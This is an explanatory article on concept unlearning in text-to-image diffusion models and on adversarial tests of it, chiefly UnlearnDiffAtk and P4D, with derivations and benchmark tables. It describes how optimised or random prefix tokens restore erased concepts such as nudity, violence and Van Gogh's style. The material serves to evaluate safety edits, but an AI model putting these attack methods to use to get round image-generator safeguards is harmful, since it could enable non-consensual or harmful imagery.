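# Testing whether unlearned text-to-image diffusion models have forgotten: adversarial prompts and worst-case robustness

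## How a concept is removed from an image generator, and how a worst-case test is defined

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train these models on vast sets of captioned images from the internet, and the trained models can often produce images the developers don't want, such as nude or violent pictures, close imitations of a living painter's work, or the likeness of a real person. Concept unlearning, or concept erasure, means editing a model after training so that it no longer generates one chosen concept (the target concept) but still generates everything else. Researchers test the edited model, called an unlearned model, by trying to make it generate the target concept. Their tests differ widely in how hard they search for a prompt that succeeds.

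The word "unlearning" comes from a narrower problem, in which the aim is generally to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on particular examples (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023, *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*). Nobody can list the examples from which a model learned nudity or a painter's style, since they may be scattered through billions of images. Developers therefore rarely have a model trained without those examples to compare with, and they judge the edit by what the edited model generates.

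### From prompt to picture

Unlearning studies usually edit Stable Diffusion, an openly released latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this design. A latent diffusion model works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, rather than on pixels, which saves much computation. An autoencoder makes the latent and can turn it back into an image.

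The text encoder first converts the prompt into an embedding, a set of vectors that guides image generation. The sampler then draws a latent of random noise. A number called the seed determines this noise, so the same prompt with a different seed gives a different picture. A network called the denoiser takes the noisy latent, the embedding and the step number, and predicts which part of the latent is noise. The sampler removes some of the predicted noise and passes the latent back to the denoiser. After tens of these steps, a decoder converts the final latent into pixels.

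To train the denoiser, developers take a real image, add a known amount of noise to its latent, and penalise the network for guessing that noise wrongly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z_t,\,c,\,t,\,\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise that the developers added, $z_t$ is the latent at noise level $t$, $c$ is the embedding of the caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise that a denoiser with weights $\theta$ predicts. The loss is the squared error of this prediction, averaged over images, captions, noise levels and draws of noise.

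At generation time a further device, classifier-free guidance, makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. The denoiser makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t,c,t) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right], \quad \alpha > 1$$

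The bracketed term is what the prompt adds to the prediction, and one can think of it as the direction of the concept. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and larger values move the prediction further in that direction.

The prompt enters the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. Each has two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, that multiply a text embedding $c_i$ to give a key $k_i = W_k c_i$ and a value $v_i = W_v c_i$. The partly denoised image supplies queries. Where a query matches a key, the layer mixes the corresponding value into that region of the image, so keys determine where a word acts and values determine what it adds. The other layers do not receive the text. In a 2023 paper on erasure, Gandikota and colleagues compared cross-attention with self-attention, which relates parts of the image to one another, while Stable Diffusion generated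 cars. The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word "car" appearing in the prompt, whereas self-attention contributed car features with or without the word. An edit confined to cross-attention therefore changes how words in the prompt affect the image.

### Why developers edit the weights

An obvious safeguard is a filter that checks finished images and blocks harmful ones. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with one, but the code and weights were public, so anyone running the model on their own computer can switch the filter off.

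Another option is to clean the training data and retrain the model from scratch. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did this, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues tested the result by generating images from the 4,703 prompts of I2P, the Inappropriate Image Prompts dataset, and running a nudity detector over them. The detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a reduction of a little under half. Users also complained that the cleaning might have hurt overall image quality. Schramowski and colleagues published I2P in 2023 with their method Safe Latent Diffusion. The dataset covers nudity, violence, illegal activity and other harmful content, and many of its prompts contain no explicit word, which makes it a harder test than a list of forbidden terms. Most later tests of harmful content draw on it.

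There is also a legal reason. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits using an AI system to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It also prohibits marketing a system that makes such images if that is its purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Both prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

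Editing the weights looks more attractive than these options because it takes minutes or hours on one machine and puts the safeguard in the model itself, rather than in a separate program that the user can delete.

### ESD: training away from the concept

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, is the method of Gandikota and colleagues. It fine-tunes the denoiser and needs no images, only the name of the concept. Its starting point is a formula for the distribution that the edited model should have:

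$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The original weights are $\theta^*$, the new ones $\theta$. The denominator is the probability that image $x$ shows concept $c$, so the more an image looks like the concept, the more the formula cuts its probability, and $\eta$ sets how severely. A diffusion model offers a denoiser and no direct access to these probabilities, which is why the derivation has two more steps. Bayes' rule turns the gradient of $\log P(c\mid x)$ into the gradient of $\log P(x\mid c)$ minus that of $\log P(x)$. A result from statistics, Tweedie's formula, then lets a noise prediction stand in for each gradient. The outcome is the training target:

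$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the concept direction from the guidance formula. Guidance adds a multiple of it to the unconditional prediction, while ESD subtracts a multiple of it. When $\eta = 1$, the target and the original model's prediction for the prompt are the same distance from the unconditional prediction, in opposite directions.

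In each training step, the model being edited partly denoises an image for the prompt $c$. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The training code combines these two predictions into the target and adjusts the edited model's weights to bring its own prediction closer to it. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 steps with one image per step.

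The two variants of ESD, ESD-x and ESD-u, adjust different weights. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers. When it was used to erase Van Gogh's style, the style disappeared for prompts containing his name, and other painters' styles stayed nearly unchanged. ESD-u changes the remaining layers, and erasing Van Gogh's style with it also weakened features of that style in images made in the manner of other artists. This wider effect is unwanted when erasing a named style but useful when erasing nudity, which can appear under prompts that never mention it.

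The target contains only one text condition, the description of the concept. It doesn't include the many other prompts that might lead to the same picture, so whether the edit carries over to them depends on how the network generalises. Nonetheless, the claim made for ESD in 2023 was that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Most of the adversarial tests of the following years are relevant to this claim.

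### UCE: rewriting the link between words and pictures

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, involves no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, solve an equation for new values of the cross-attention matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$. The developer supplies a list $E$ of concepts to edit and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve. For every $c_i$ in $E$ the developer also picks a target output $v_i^*$, and the new matrix $W$ has to minimise

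$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2$$

The left-hand sum pulls the edited concepts to their new outputs, and the right-hand sum holds the preserved ones where they were. This is a least-squares problem, and setting its derivative to zero gives the answer in one step. Let $y_k$ be the output that the developer wants for the $k$-th embedding on the two lists together: the new target if the concept is on list $E$, the old output if it is on list $P$. Then

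$$W = \Big(\sum_{k} y_k\, c_k^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{k} c_k\, c_k^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings together span the whole embedding space. *Empty SPACE* (2026), a method that repeats this kind of edit and produces a sparse matrix, uses a version with a third term that guarantees the inverse exists.

To erase an artist, UCE sets $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}}c_*$, where $c_*$ is the embedding of a more generic term, such as "art". The artist's name then produces the keys and values of "art". To erase nudity, $c_*$ is the embedding of an empty prompt. The edit takes less than a minute.

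UCE can erase many concepts at once, but image quality drops sharply when there are too many. Gandikota and colleagues erased growing numbers of artists and measured image quality with FID, a distance between generated and real pictures where lower is better. FID rose from 14.49 for the unedited model to 15.09 after 100 erasures and 72.40 after 500, when pictures also matched their prompts far less well. This is a failure of retention, which is how well the unlearned model still generates what it was not supposed to lose. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists a later method, EMCID, that handles over 1,000 simultaneous edits.

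The UCE objective has terms only for the embeddings on the two lists. A tester can therefore look for prompts with other embeddings that still lead to the target concept, since the objective doesn't rule them out. UCE also changes only $W_k$ and $W_v$, so every layer that shapes the image without using the text stays unchanged.

Five other methods appear often in the tests:

- Concept Ablation fine-tunes the model so that prompts for the target concept give pictures of a broader substitute, for example a generic painting in place of a particular painter's.
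- Forget-Me-Not fine-tunes the model to weaken the attention that the image pays to the words for the concept.
- Safe Latent Diffusion leaves the weights alone and steers each generation away from unsafe content, so a user who controls the code can remove it.
- MACE trains a small low-rank adapter for each concept and merges the adapters by a closed-form step, for up to 100 concepts; *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) adds that the separate training makes it expensive.
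- Receler adds small eraser modules to the model and trains them against adversarial prompts.

### What testers ask the model to forget

*To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides unlearning into three tasks, and most later studies keep this division. The first is removing harmful concepts, usually tested with prompts from I2P. The second is removing an artist's style, very often Van Gogh's. The third is removing an everyday class of object, such as churches or parachutes. Nobody needs to suppress these objects, but a program can recognise them reliably. Some studies also remove the likenesses of celebrities.

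Each task needs a detector, a classifier that decides whether the concept is in an image. Zhang and colleagues use NudeNet for nudity, Q16 for other harmful content, a network with 129 style classes for paintings, and the standard image classifier ResNet-50 for objects. These detectors make mistakes, which affect every score below. Style would be hard to judge even with a perfect classifier, because people disagree about how closely an image must resemble Van Gogh's work to count as his style.

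### The average and the worst case

A developer who types a few hundred ordinary prompts into an unlearned model, and counts how often the concept appears, estimates an average. Write $f_{\theta'}(p,\xi)$ for the image that the edited model makes from prompt $p$ and initial noise $\xi$, and let $O$ equal 1 if that image truly contains the target concept and 0 if it does not. The chance that one prompt brings the concept back is

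$$q(p) = \Pr_{\xi}\left[O(f_{\theta'}(p,\xi)) = 1\right]$$

and the average over ordinary use is the expected value of $q(p)$ when $p$ comes from the stream of prompts that ordinary users write. The worst-case question concerns the most damaging prompt in a set of allowed prompts $\mathcal{P}$:

$$R_{\max} = \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\; q(p)$$

An unlearned model is robust in the worst case if $R_{\max}$ is low. $R_{\max}$ can be much higher than the average. Suppose that $\mathcal{P}$ holds a million equally common prompts, that one of them restores the concept nine times in ten, and that the rest never do. The average is then about one in a million and the worst case is 90%. The average is the right measure of accidental exposure, but a poor measure of the risk from a person who wants the forbidden picture, because that person will look for the one prompt that works and can share it with others.

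The idea comes from research on image classifiers, where attackers look for the smallest change to a photograph that makes the classifier name the wrong object. Zhang and colleagues applied it to unlearned models. Their allowed set consists of prompts made by adding three to five tokens (words or fragments of words) to the front of an original prompt. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, instead use all embeddings within a fixed distance of the concept's own embedding, along a chosen group of relevant directions. Many of these embeddings correspond to no text that anybody could type. A worst-case figure can be interpreted only alongside its allowed set, and enlarging the set can raise the figure but never lower it. Mansi and colleagues bound the probability of failure for a point drawn from a stated distribution on their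 set, which is an average over the set rather than its maximum.

### Why a failed search proves less than a successful one

Testers can't try every prompt, because even five extra tokens from a vocabulary of tens of thousands give more combinations than any computer could run through an image generator. They search for prompts that bring the concept back instead. A search can show that the model still produces the concept, but not that no prompt would produce it.

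If the search finds a prompt $\hat{p}$ that restores the concept, then $q(\hat{p}) \le R_{\max}$, so the worst case is at least that bad. Anyone with the prompt and the seed can check the result. A critic could dispute it only by arguing that the detector misclassified the image or that the prompt should not have been in the allowed set. If the search finds nothing, the tester learns only that these attempts failed. A better optimiser or a longer run might have succeeded. When Mansi and colleagues tested a UCE-edited model, the success rate of their searches rose from 0% with a budget of 100 queries to 65% with 10,000.

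Failed attempts to restore a concept still provide some information. If a tester draws 300 prompts at random and none restores the concept, they can be 95% confident that the average failure rate for prompts of that kind is below about 1%. No similar calculation exists for the worst case, because the worst prompt may not be among the 300. A low score from a weak search is therefore poor evidence of robustness. A low score is better evidence when the search is strong and has broken comparable models, but it is still not proof.

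### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker has and may do. For unlearned image models, threat models differ mainly in the attacker's access to the model. White-box attackers can use its weights and gradients to estimate how each small change to a prompt would alter the denoiser's error. Black-box attackers have neither, so they either send prompts and look at the images, or build their prompts without querying the model at all, usually with the help of a similar model that they control.

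Tests also differ in whether they adapt their prompts to the model. An adaptive attack searches for prompts that work against the particular model under test, while a fixed prompt set is made once and reused on every model. Studies tend to pair white-box access with adaptive attacks and black-box access with fixed sets, but black-box attacks can also be adaptive. For example, someone can send prompts to an online service and refine them after each image without access to the weights. Fixed sets take little work to run and make models easy to compare. They can become less effective over time, since a developer can train against a published list. A prompt tuned for one model may also miss a weakness in another that a fresh search would find.

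The realistic threat model depends on how the developer releases the model. If the weights are public, any user could mount a white-box attack, and could also bypass the text encoder by feeding in embeddings directly. If the model is behind a paid service, users can only enter text, so a white-box test gives attackers more access than they have in practice. It is still a more informative test of whether the edit worked, because a stronger search is less likely to miss a prompt that still produces the concept.

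The threat model also specifies how many tokens the attacker may add, how many optimisation steps or queries they may use, and how many images they may generate from each finished prompt.

### Attack success rate and no-attack rate

The standard score is the attack success rate (ASR). Testers start from $n$ original prompts, search for an adversarial version $\hat{p}_i$ of each, generate an image from it and apply the detector $D$, which returns 1 if it finds the concept:

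$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\left(f_{\theta'}(\hat{p}_i,\xi_i)\right)$$

The formula applies as written when the tester generates one image per prompt. If the tester allows several tries with different seeds, a prompt usually counts as a success when any of the images shows the concept, so extra tries can raise the ASR but never lower it. An ASR reported without the number of tries is hard to interpret and cannot be compared with one from another study.

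ASR is an average over the results of searches, not over ordinary prompts. If the detector is right, ASR is a lower limit on the share of original prompts that have at least one successful variant within the attacker's reach. An ASR of 30% means that testers found a successful variant for 30% of the prompts and none for the rest.

The no-attack rate is the same share measured on the original prompts. Zhang and colleagues call it the pre-attack success rate. They also count prompts that succeed without changes as successes in the final ASR, so the attack's contribution is the difference between the two rates. If the ASR is 70%, a no-attack rate of 5% means that the attack produced most of the successes, while a no-attack rate of 65% means that the edit had already failed on most of the original prompts and the attack added little.

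### Two meanings of "forget"

When an unlearned model receives the prompt "image of a dog" and returns a clean picture with no dog in it, there are two possible explanations, which *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) calls guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit redirects generation away from dogs, but the model could still produce one if another input led it to. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the model unlikely to produce dogs in general, and a prompt for a dog yields something similar that the model can still draw.

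The image alone can't show which has happened. Lu and colleagues point out that a diffusion model returns a coherent image even when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters. If a prompt for a dog produces an image without one, the model may be unable to draw dogs, or it may no longer connect the word "dog" to them. Judging by its formula, UCE looks like avoidance, since it changes what a word stands for and leaves the rest of the denoiser untouched. ESD is harder to classify from its formula, and the question needs experiments.

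A successful adversarial prompt is strong evidence that the concept was not removed. The evidence is strongest when the prompt is a few odd words, because a long or freely optimised input might describe the concept in enough detail for the model to assemble it from other concepts. A failed attack is consistent with removal, but also with a model that still has the concept and avoids generating it except on prompts nobody has found yet.

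Whether suppression is enough depends on how the model is used. It may be enough for a company that runs its own service and lets customers type only text, if it holds for all the text they can type. It is less likely to be enough for a developer who publishes the weights, because users can then supply inputs that are not words, train the model further, and search for whatever the edit left in the weights. However, Lu and colleagues expect removal to damage neighbouring concepts more than suppression does, so a model that resists every attack may also have lost the ability to draw wolves, for example.

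## UnlearnDiffAtk: prompts optimised against the unlearned model itself

In 2023 developers had several unlearning methods but no systematic benchmark for how well the edits withstood deliberate attempts to get around them. Zhang and colleagues built one around their own attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, and presented it at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024. The attack is white-box and adaptive. It adds a few tokens to the start of a prompt that the unlearned model should handle safely, and it uses the model's own gradients to choose them.

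A gradient search needs a score that shows whether a small change to the prompt is an improvement. UnlearnDiffAtk computes this score using only the unlearned model and a picture that shows the target concept. Earlier attacks on image generators usually needed a second model. Some used an unedited diffusion model as a reference for the attacked model to match, which adds a lot of computation. Others scored the finished pictures with an image classifier, which helps only if the attacker has a good one for the target concept.

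### Using the denoiser as a classifier

A diffusion classifier uses a text-to-image diffusion model to decide which of several prompts best describes an existing picture. It adds noise to the picture's latent and runs the denoiser once for each prompt. The prompt that fits the picture best should give the smallest error.

Let $x$ be the picture, $x_t$ its latent with noise at level $t$, and $\theta'$ the weights of the unlearned model. The denoising error under prompt $c$ is

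$$\ell(c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

This is the denoiser's training loss, except that the weights stay fixed and the average covers one picture and one prompt instead of a whole training set.

Bayes' rule turns the probability of a picture given a prompt into the probability of a prompt given a picture:

$$P(c_i\mid x) = \frac{P(c_i)\,P(x\mid c_i)}{\sum_j P(c_j)\,P(x\mid c_j)}$$

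The sum runs over a list of candidate prompts. If all of them are equally likely beforehand, the terms $P(c_i)$ and $P(c_j)$ cancel. A diffusion model gives no direct value for $P(x\mid c)$, so the diffusion classifier relies on an approximation in which the probability falls exponentially as the denoising error grows: $P(x\mid c) \propto \exp(-\ell(c))$. Substituting this gives

$$P(c_i\mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\ell(c_i))}{\sum_j \exp(-\ell(c_j))}$$

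Zhang and colleagues fix a target picture $x_{\text{tgt}}$ that shows the forbidden concept and search for the adversarial prompt $\hat{c}$ with the highest probability given that picture. If adding certain tokens to the prompt makes the unlearned model much better at removing noise from a picture of a church, for example, the same tokens will probably move the model towards pictures of churches when it starts from pure noise.

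### From a probability to a single loss

Computing this fraction directly would be expensive, since every error in the denominator takes many runs of the denoiser. It is also unclear which prompts belong on the list. A few steps of algebra remove both problems. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by $\exp(-\ell(c_i))$ leaves only differences between errors:

$$P(c_i\mid x) = \frac{1}{\sum_j \exp\left(\ell(c_i)-\ell(c_j)\right)}$$

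To make this probability as large as possible for $\hat{c}$, the attacker has to make the denominator as small as possible:

$$\min_{\hat{c}}\; \sum_j \exp\left(\ell(\hat{c})-\ell(c_j)\right)$$

The next step is Jensen's inequality. For a convex function such as the exponential, the value at the midpoint of two numbers is at most the average of the values at those two numbers. The difference $\ell(\hat{c})-\ell(c_j)$ is the midpoint of $2\ell(\hat{c})$ and $-2\ell(c_j)$, so

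$$\exp\left(\ell(\hat{c})-\ell(c_j)\right) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\left(2\ell(\hat{c})\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\left(-2\ell(c_j)\right)$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $\hat{c}$. The exponential always rises with its argument, so minimising that term is the same as minimising $\ell(\hat{c})$. The problem becomes

$$\min_{\hat{c}}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta'}(x_{\text{tgt},t},\hat{c},t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

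The attacker no longer needs the list of other prompts and looks for the prompt that gives the unlearned model the smallest error in denoising the target picture.

The bound is a poor numerical estimate. If $\ell(\hat{c})=1$ and $\ell(c_j)=3$, the left-hand side is about 0.14 and the right-hand side about 3.70. The two sides are equal only when $\ell(\hat{c})=-\ell(c_j)$, which requires both errors to be zero because errors can't be negative. The final loss therefore doesn't show how probable the adversarial prompt is compared with any other. Loss values for different target pictures aren't comparable either, because some pictures are easier to denoise than others.

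However, using the bound may not change which prompt is best. Zhang and colleagues work through the case of two classes, for example "in Van Gogh's style" and "not in Van Gogh's style". The sum is then $1+\exp(\ell(\hat{c})-\ell(c_2))$, where $c_2$ is the other class. Since $\ell(c_2)$ doesn't change during the search, the prompt that minimises the sum also minimises $\ell(\hat{c})$. They call the bound tight in this case, which is true in the sense that it gives the same best prompt, although its numerical value differs. The same reasoning works for a longer list of alternatives if the list stays fixed, because $\exp(\ell(\hat{c}))$ is a common factor of all the terms for the other prompts and the remaining factor is constant. It fails if the alternatives change along with $\hat{c}$.

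With or without the bound, the objective isn't specific to the target concept. If a picture shows a church in snow, a prompt can reduce the error by describing the snow better. The loss therefore only guides the search, and the detector must still check whether the finished image contains a church.

### P4D and the cost of a second model

Chin and colleagues developed a similar attack at the same time. Its name is P4D, short for Prompting4Debugging, and it serves as the main comparison in the benchmark. With $\theta^*$ for the weights of the original model, $c$ for the original inappropriate prompt and $z_t$ for the latent during generation, its objective is

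$$\min_{\hat{c}}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,\hat{c},t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

P4D searches for an adversarial prompt that brings the unlearned model's noise prediction close to the original model's prediction for the original prompt. UnlearnDiffAtk replaces the original model's prediction with the true noise $\epsilon$, so it doesn't need to run a second denoiser during the search.

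Zhang and colleagues measured the time saved on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. UnlearnDiffAtk took an average of 26.29 minutes to produce one adversarial prompt for harmful concepts, compared with 34.70 minutes for P4D. The averages were 38.87 and 50.79 minutes for style, and 31.32 and 43.65 minutes for objects. UnlearnDiffAtk therefore takes roughly a quarter less time, but running all 1,625 prompts in the harmful-concept test would still take about a month on one card for each unlearned model.

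The main experiments used an unedited model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, to generate the target pictures. All the unlearned models in the benchmark are edited versions of it. Unlike P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk used the unedited model only once, before the search started, and an attacker could take the pictures from somewhere else. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the success rate against ESD fell from 76.05% to 73.94% for nudity, a difference of three prompts out of 142. It stayed at 60% for churches and rose slightly for Van Gogh's style. They also found that pictures from the internet worked, but they give only examples and no score. An attacker who has the unlearned weights therefore doesn't need the original model, which matters if a developer has released only the edited version.

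### How the benchmark runs

UnlearnDiffAtk searches for adversarial prompts using projected gradient descent. It starts with a prompt from the test set and adds tokens to the front, three for styles and objects and five for harmful concepts, whose prompts tend to be longer. The attack computes the loss at 50 sampled time steps and its gradient with respect to the added tokens' embeddings, then updates those embeddings using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.01. The updated embeddings usually don't match any real tokens, so a projection step maps them back to actual text. Without this step, the attacker would be feeding the model embeddings that are not words, which is a different threat model. The attack repeats this process for 40 iterations.

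The attack adds tokens in front of the original prompt, which still describes the picture, so the new tokens only have to undo the suppression. Zhang and colleagues also keep each prompt's seed and guidance scale, so the attack can't succeed just by drawing new noise.

All the unlearned models derive from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Zhang and colleagues tested each one only on the tasks its developers designed it for. They tested ESD, Forget-Me-Not and Safe Latent Diffusion (in its strongest setting) on the harmful concepts; ESD, Forget-Me-Not, Concept Ablation and UCE on Van Gogh's style; and ESD and Forget-Me-Not on the objects. UCE's developers had also used it against nudity, but Zhang and colleagues left that test out because they couldn't reproduce the results.

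The harmful-concept prompts come from I2P. The benchmark tests style with 50 prompts for paintings by Van Gogh, following the original ESD study. GPT-4 wrote 50 prompts for each object class, and a check confirmed that the unedited model drew the right object from them. The team trained its style detector on WikiArt. Q16, the detector for violence and illegal activity, recognises inappropriate pictures in general, so a success in the violence test doesn't necessarily mean the picture shows violence.

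### Harmful concepts

The published version of the study gives these attack success rates for the three kinds of harmful content. The figures for both attacks include the prompts that succeeded unchanged.

| Task (number of prompts) | Unlearned model | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity (142) | ESD | 20.42% | 69.71% | 76.05% |
| | Forget-Me-Not | 88.03% | 97.89% | 97.89% |
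| | Safe Latent Diffusion | 33.10% | 77.46% | 82.39% |
| Violence (756) | ESD | 27.12% | 80.56% | 80.82% |
| | Forget-Me-Not | 43.39% | 85.85% | 84.13% |
| | Safe Latent Diffusion | 22.93% | 62.43% | 62.57% |
| Illegal activity (727) | ESD | 30.99% | 85.83% | 85.01% |
| | Forget-Me-Not | 32.83% | 88.03% | 86.66% |
| | Safe Latent Diffusion | 27.78% | 81.98% | 82.81% |

In the table, UnlearnDiffAtk has a success rate of 76.05% against ESD on nudity, or 108 of 142 prompts. ESD produced nudity for 29 prompts (20.42%) without any attack. The attack succeeded on 79 of the other 113 prompts (70%) and failed on 34. Most of the success rate in this case therefore comes from the attack.

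Forget-Me-Not has a much higher score, 97.89%, mostly because the edit had largely failed on this test before the attack. The model produced nudity for 125 of the 142 unmodified prompts, which an ordinary user would have noticed. The attack raised this to 139 by succeeding on 14 of the remaining 17. The high score is therefore not evidence that Forget-Me-Not is especially vulnerable to adversarial prompts, and 17 prompts are too few to support a comparison with ESD.

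Zhang and colleagues say they confirmed before testing that the unlearned models couldn't generate the unwanted images from the original prompts. Their own no-attack figures contradict this, since even the lowest in the table, for ESD on nudity, is 20.42%. Some of these cases may be detector errors, but such errors can hardly account for a rate of 88%.

The two attacks are almost equally effective. Against ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds on nine more prompts than P4D for nudity and two more for violence, while P4D is slightly ahead for illegal activity. UnlearnDiffAtk's clearer advantage is speed. The similar results are useful for judging the unlearned models because two searches with different objectives found mostly the same edits to fail.

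### Van Gogh's style and four objects

Style is harder to score, so the benchmark uses two criteria. Under the top-1 criterion, an image counts as a success if the style classifier ranks Van Gogh first among 129 styles. Under the top-3 criterion, Van Gogh only has to rank in the top three. Zhang and colleagues added the top-3 criterion because some images that looked to them like Van Gogh's work failed the top-1 criterion.

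| Unlearned model | No attack, top-1 | P4D, top-1 | UnlearnDiffAtk, top-1 | No attack, top-3 | P4D, top-3 | UnlearnDiffAtk, top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 30% | 32% | 16% | 78% | 76% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 10% | 54% | 56% | 32% | 90% | 90% |
| Concept Ablation | 12% | 68% | 77% | 52% | 94% | 92% |
| UCE | 62% | 98% | 94% | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The 77% for Concept Ablation must be wrong, because a rate measured on 50 prompts can only be an even percentage. The text also gives ESD's top-3 rate as above 80%, but the table gives 76%.

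UCE's top-1 rate of 94%, the highest that UnlearnDiffAtk reached on this task, needs careful interpretation because 31 of the 50 prompts already produced a Van Gogh without an attack. The attack added 16, almost the same as the 15 it added against ESD, which started from one. The two models differ in how well the edit worked on ordinary prompts, where UCE did far worse in this replication.

The choice of criterion also affects how robust ESD appears. For the same images, the attack failed on about two thirds of the prompts under the top-1 criterion, but on only about a quarter under top-3. A rights holder worried about recognisable imitation might prefer the looser top-3 criterion, but it also counts images for which the classifier ranks another painter higher.

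For objects, the team erased one class at a time. A tench is a freshwater fish.

| Object | ESD, no attack | ESD, P4D | ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk | Forget-Me-Not, no attack | Forget-Me-Not, P4D | Forget-Me-Not, UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 14% | 56% | 60% | 52% | 98% | 96% |
| Parachute | 4% | 48% | 54% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Tench | 2% | 28% | 36% | 42% | 96% | 100% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 20% | 24% | 40% | 98% | 98% |

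Models edited with Forget-Me-Not again generated the erased object for 40% to 52% of the unaltered prompts, so nearly half of their final attack success rates come from failures that needed no attack. The attack added about as many successes, and it succeeded on almost every prompt where the edit had worked.

ESD did best on garbage trucks, where UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 12 of 50 prompts. ESD may have weakened the model's ability to draw garbage trucks, not just the link between the words and the image. Or the search, which was limited to three tokens and 40 iterations, may have been too weak. P4D, a different search with the same kind of access, succeeded on only 20% of prompts, which shows that a search can miss adversarial prompts that exist. The success rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

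### How much the optimisation contributes

A control in the appendix suggests that random tokens can achieve much of the attack's success against ESD. Zhang and colleagues chose the added tokens at random instead of optimising them, with 40 tries to match the attack's 40 iterations. Random text succeeded on 57.75% of the nudity prompts, compared with 69.71% for P4D and 76.05% for UnlearnDiffAtk.

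ESD failed on 29 prompts when they were unchanged, on 82 with random text added and on 108 with optimised text added. If the random and optimised searches broke mostly the same prompts, random tokens account for 53 of the 79 successes that the attack added, and the gradients account for the other 26. The comparison is fair only if the team counted successes in the same way for both. Still, much of ESD's apparent success on these prompts depended on their exact wording, which an attacker without access to the weights could have disturbed by putting arbitrary tokens in front.

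The same control includes random seeds, which give a rate of 14.01%. This rate is an average over all the images, whereas the others are shares of prompts, so it doesn't show how many prompts would fail for at least one seed.

The position of the adversarial tokens matters to some extent. UnlearnDiffAtk reached 76.05% with the tokens in front of the original prompt, 73.94% with them spread through it, 68.31% with them in the middle and 66.90% with them at the end. A likely reason is that Stable Diffusion's text encoder processes a prompt from left to right, so the tokens can change the embeddings only of words that come after them.

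The number of added tokens has a modest effect on success rates. Between three and nine tokens, UnlearnDiffAtk's rate ranged from 71.13% to 76.05%, peaking at five, the setting used in the main experiments. P4D's ranged from 65.49% to 73.24%. The two attacks were equally successful at seven tokens, so UnlearnDiffAtk's nine-prompt lead at five depends partly on the choice of length. Zhang and colleagues suggest that very long additions make the optimisation unstable. This explanation fits the figures, because a longer addition gives the attacker many more texts to choose from and should make success easier. Where the rate falls instead, the search is probably missing prompts that would work.

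Finally, the team tested the prompts that UnlearnDiffAtk had optimised against ESD on other models. On the version of Forget-Me-Not built on Stable Diffusion 1.4, these prompts produced nudity in 81.69% of cases, compared with 88.03% for the original prompts. The added tokens, which had been so effective against ESD, made this model slightly less likely to produce nudity. On versions of Forget-Me-Not built on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, the optimised prompts produced it in 39.44% and 49.30% of cases. A tester who wants worst-case figures for several models therefore has to run a new search for each one.

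### The same attack in 2026

The original benchmark's scores cover only a handful of methods from 2023 or earlier. Developers have since produced others, some of them trained to withstand adversarial prompts. *Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) ran UnlearnDiffAtk on five unlearned models as a baseline for its own attack. All five again derive from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of the methods, SPM, blocks a concept by attaching small adapters to the model, and users can move these adapters to other models without retraining them.

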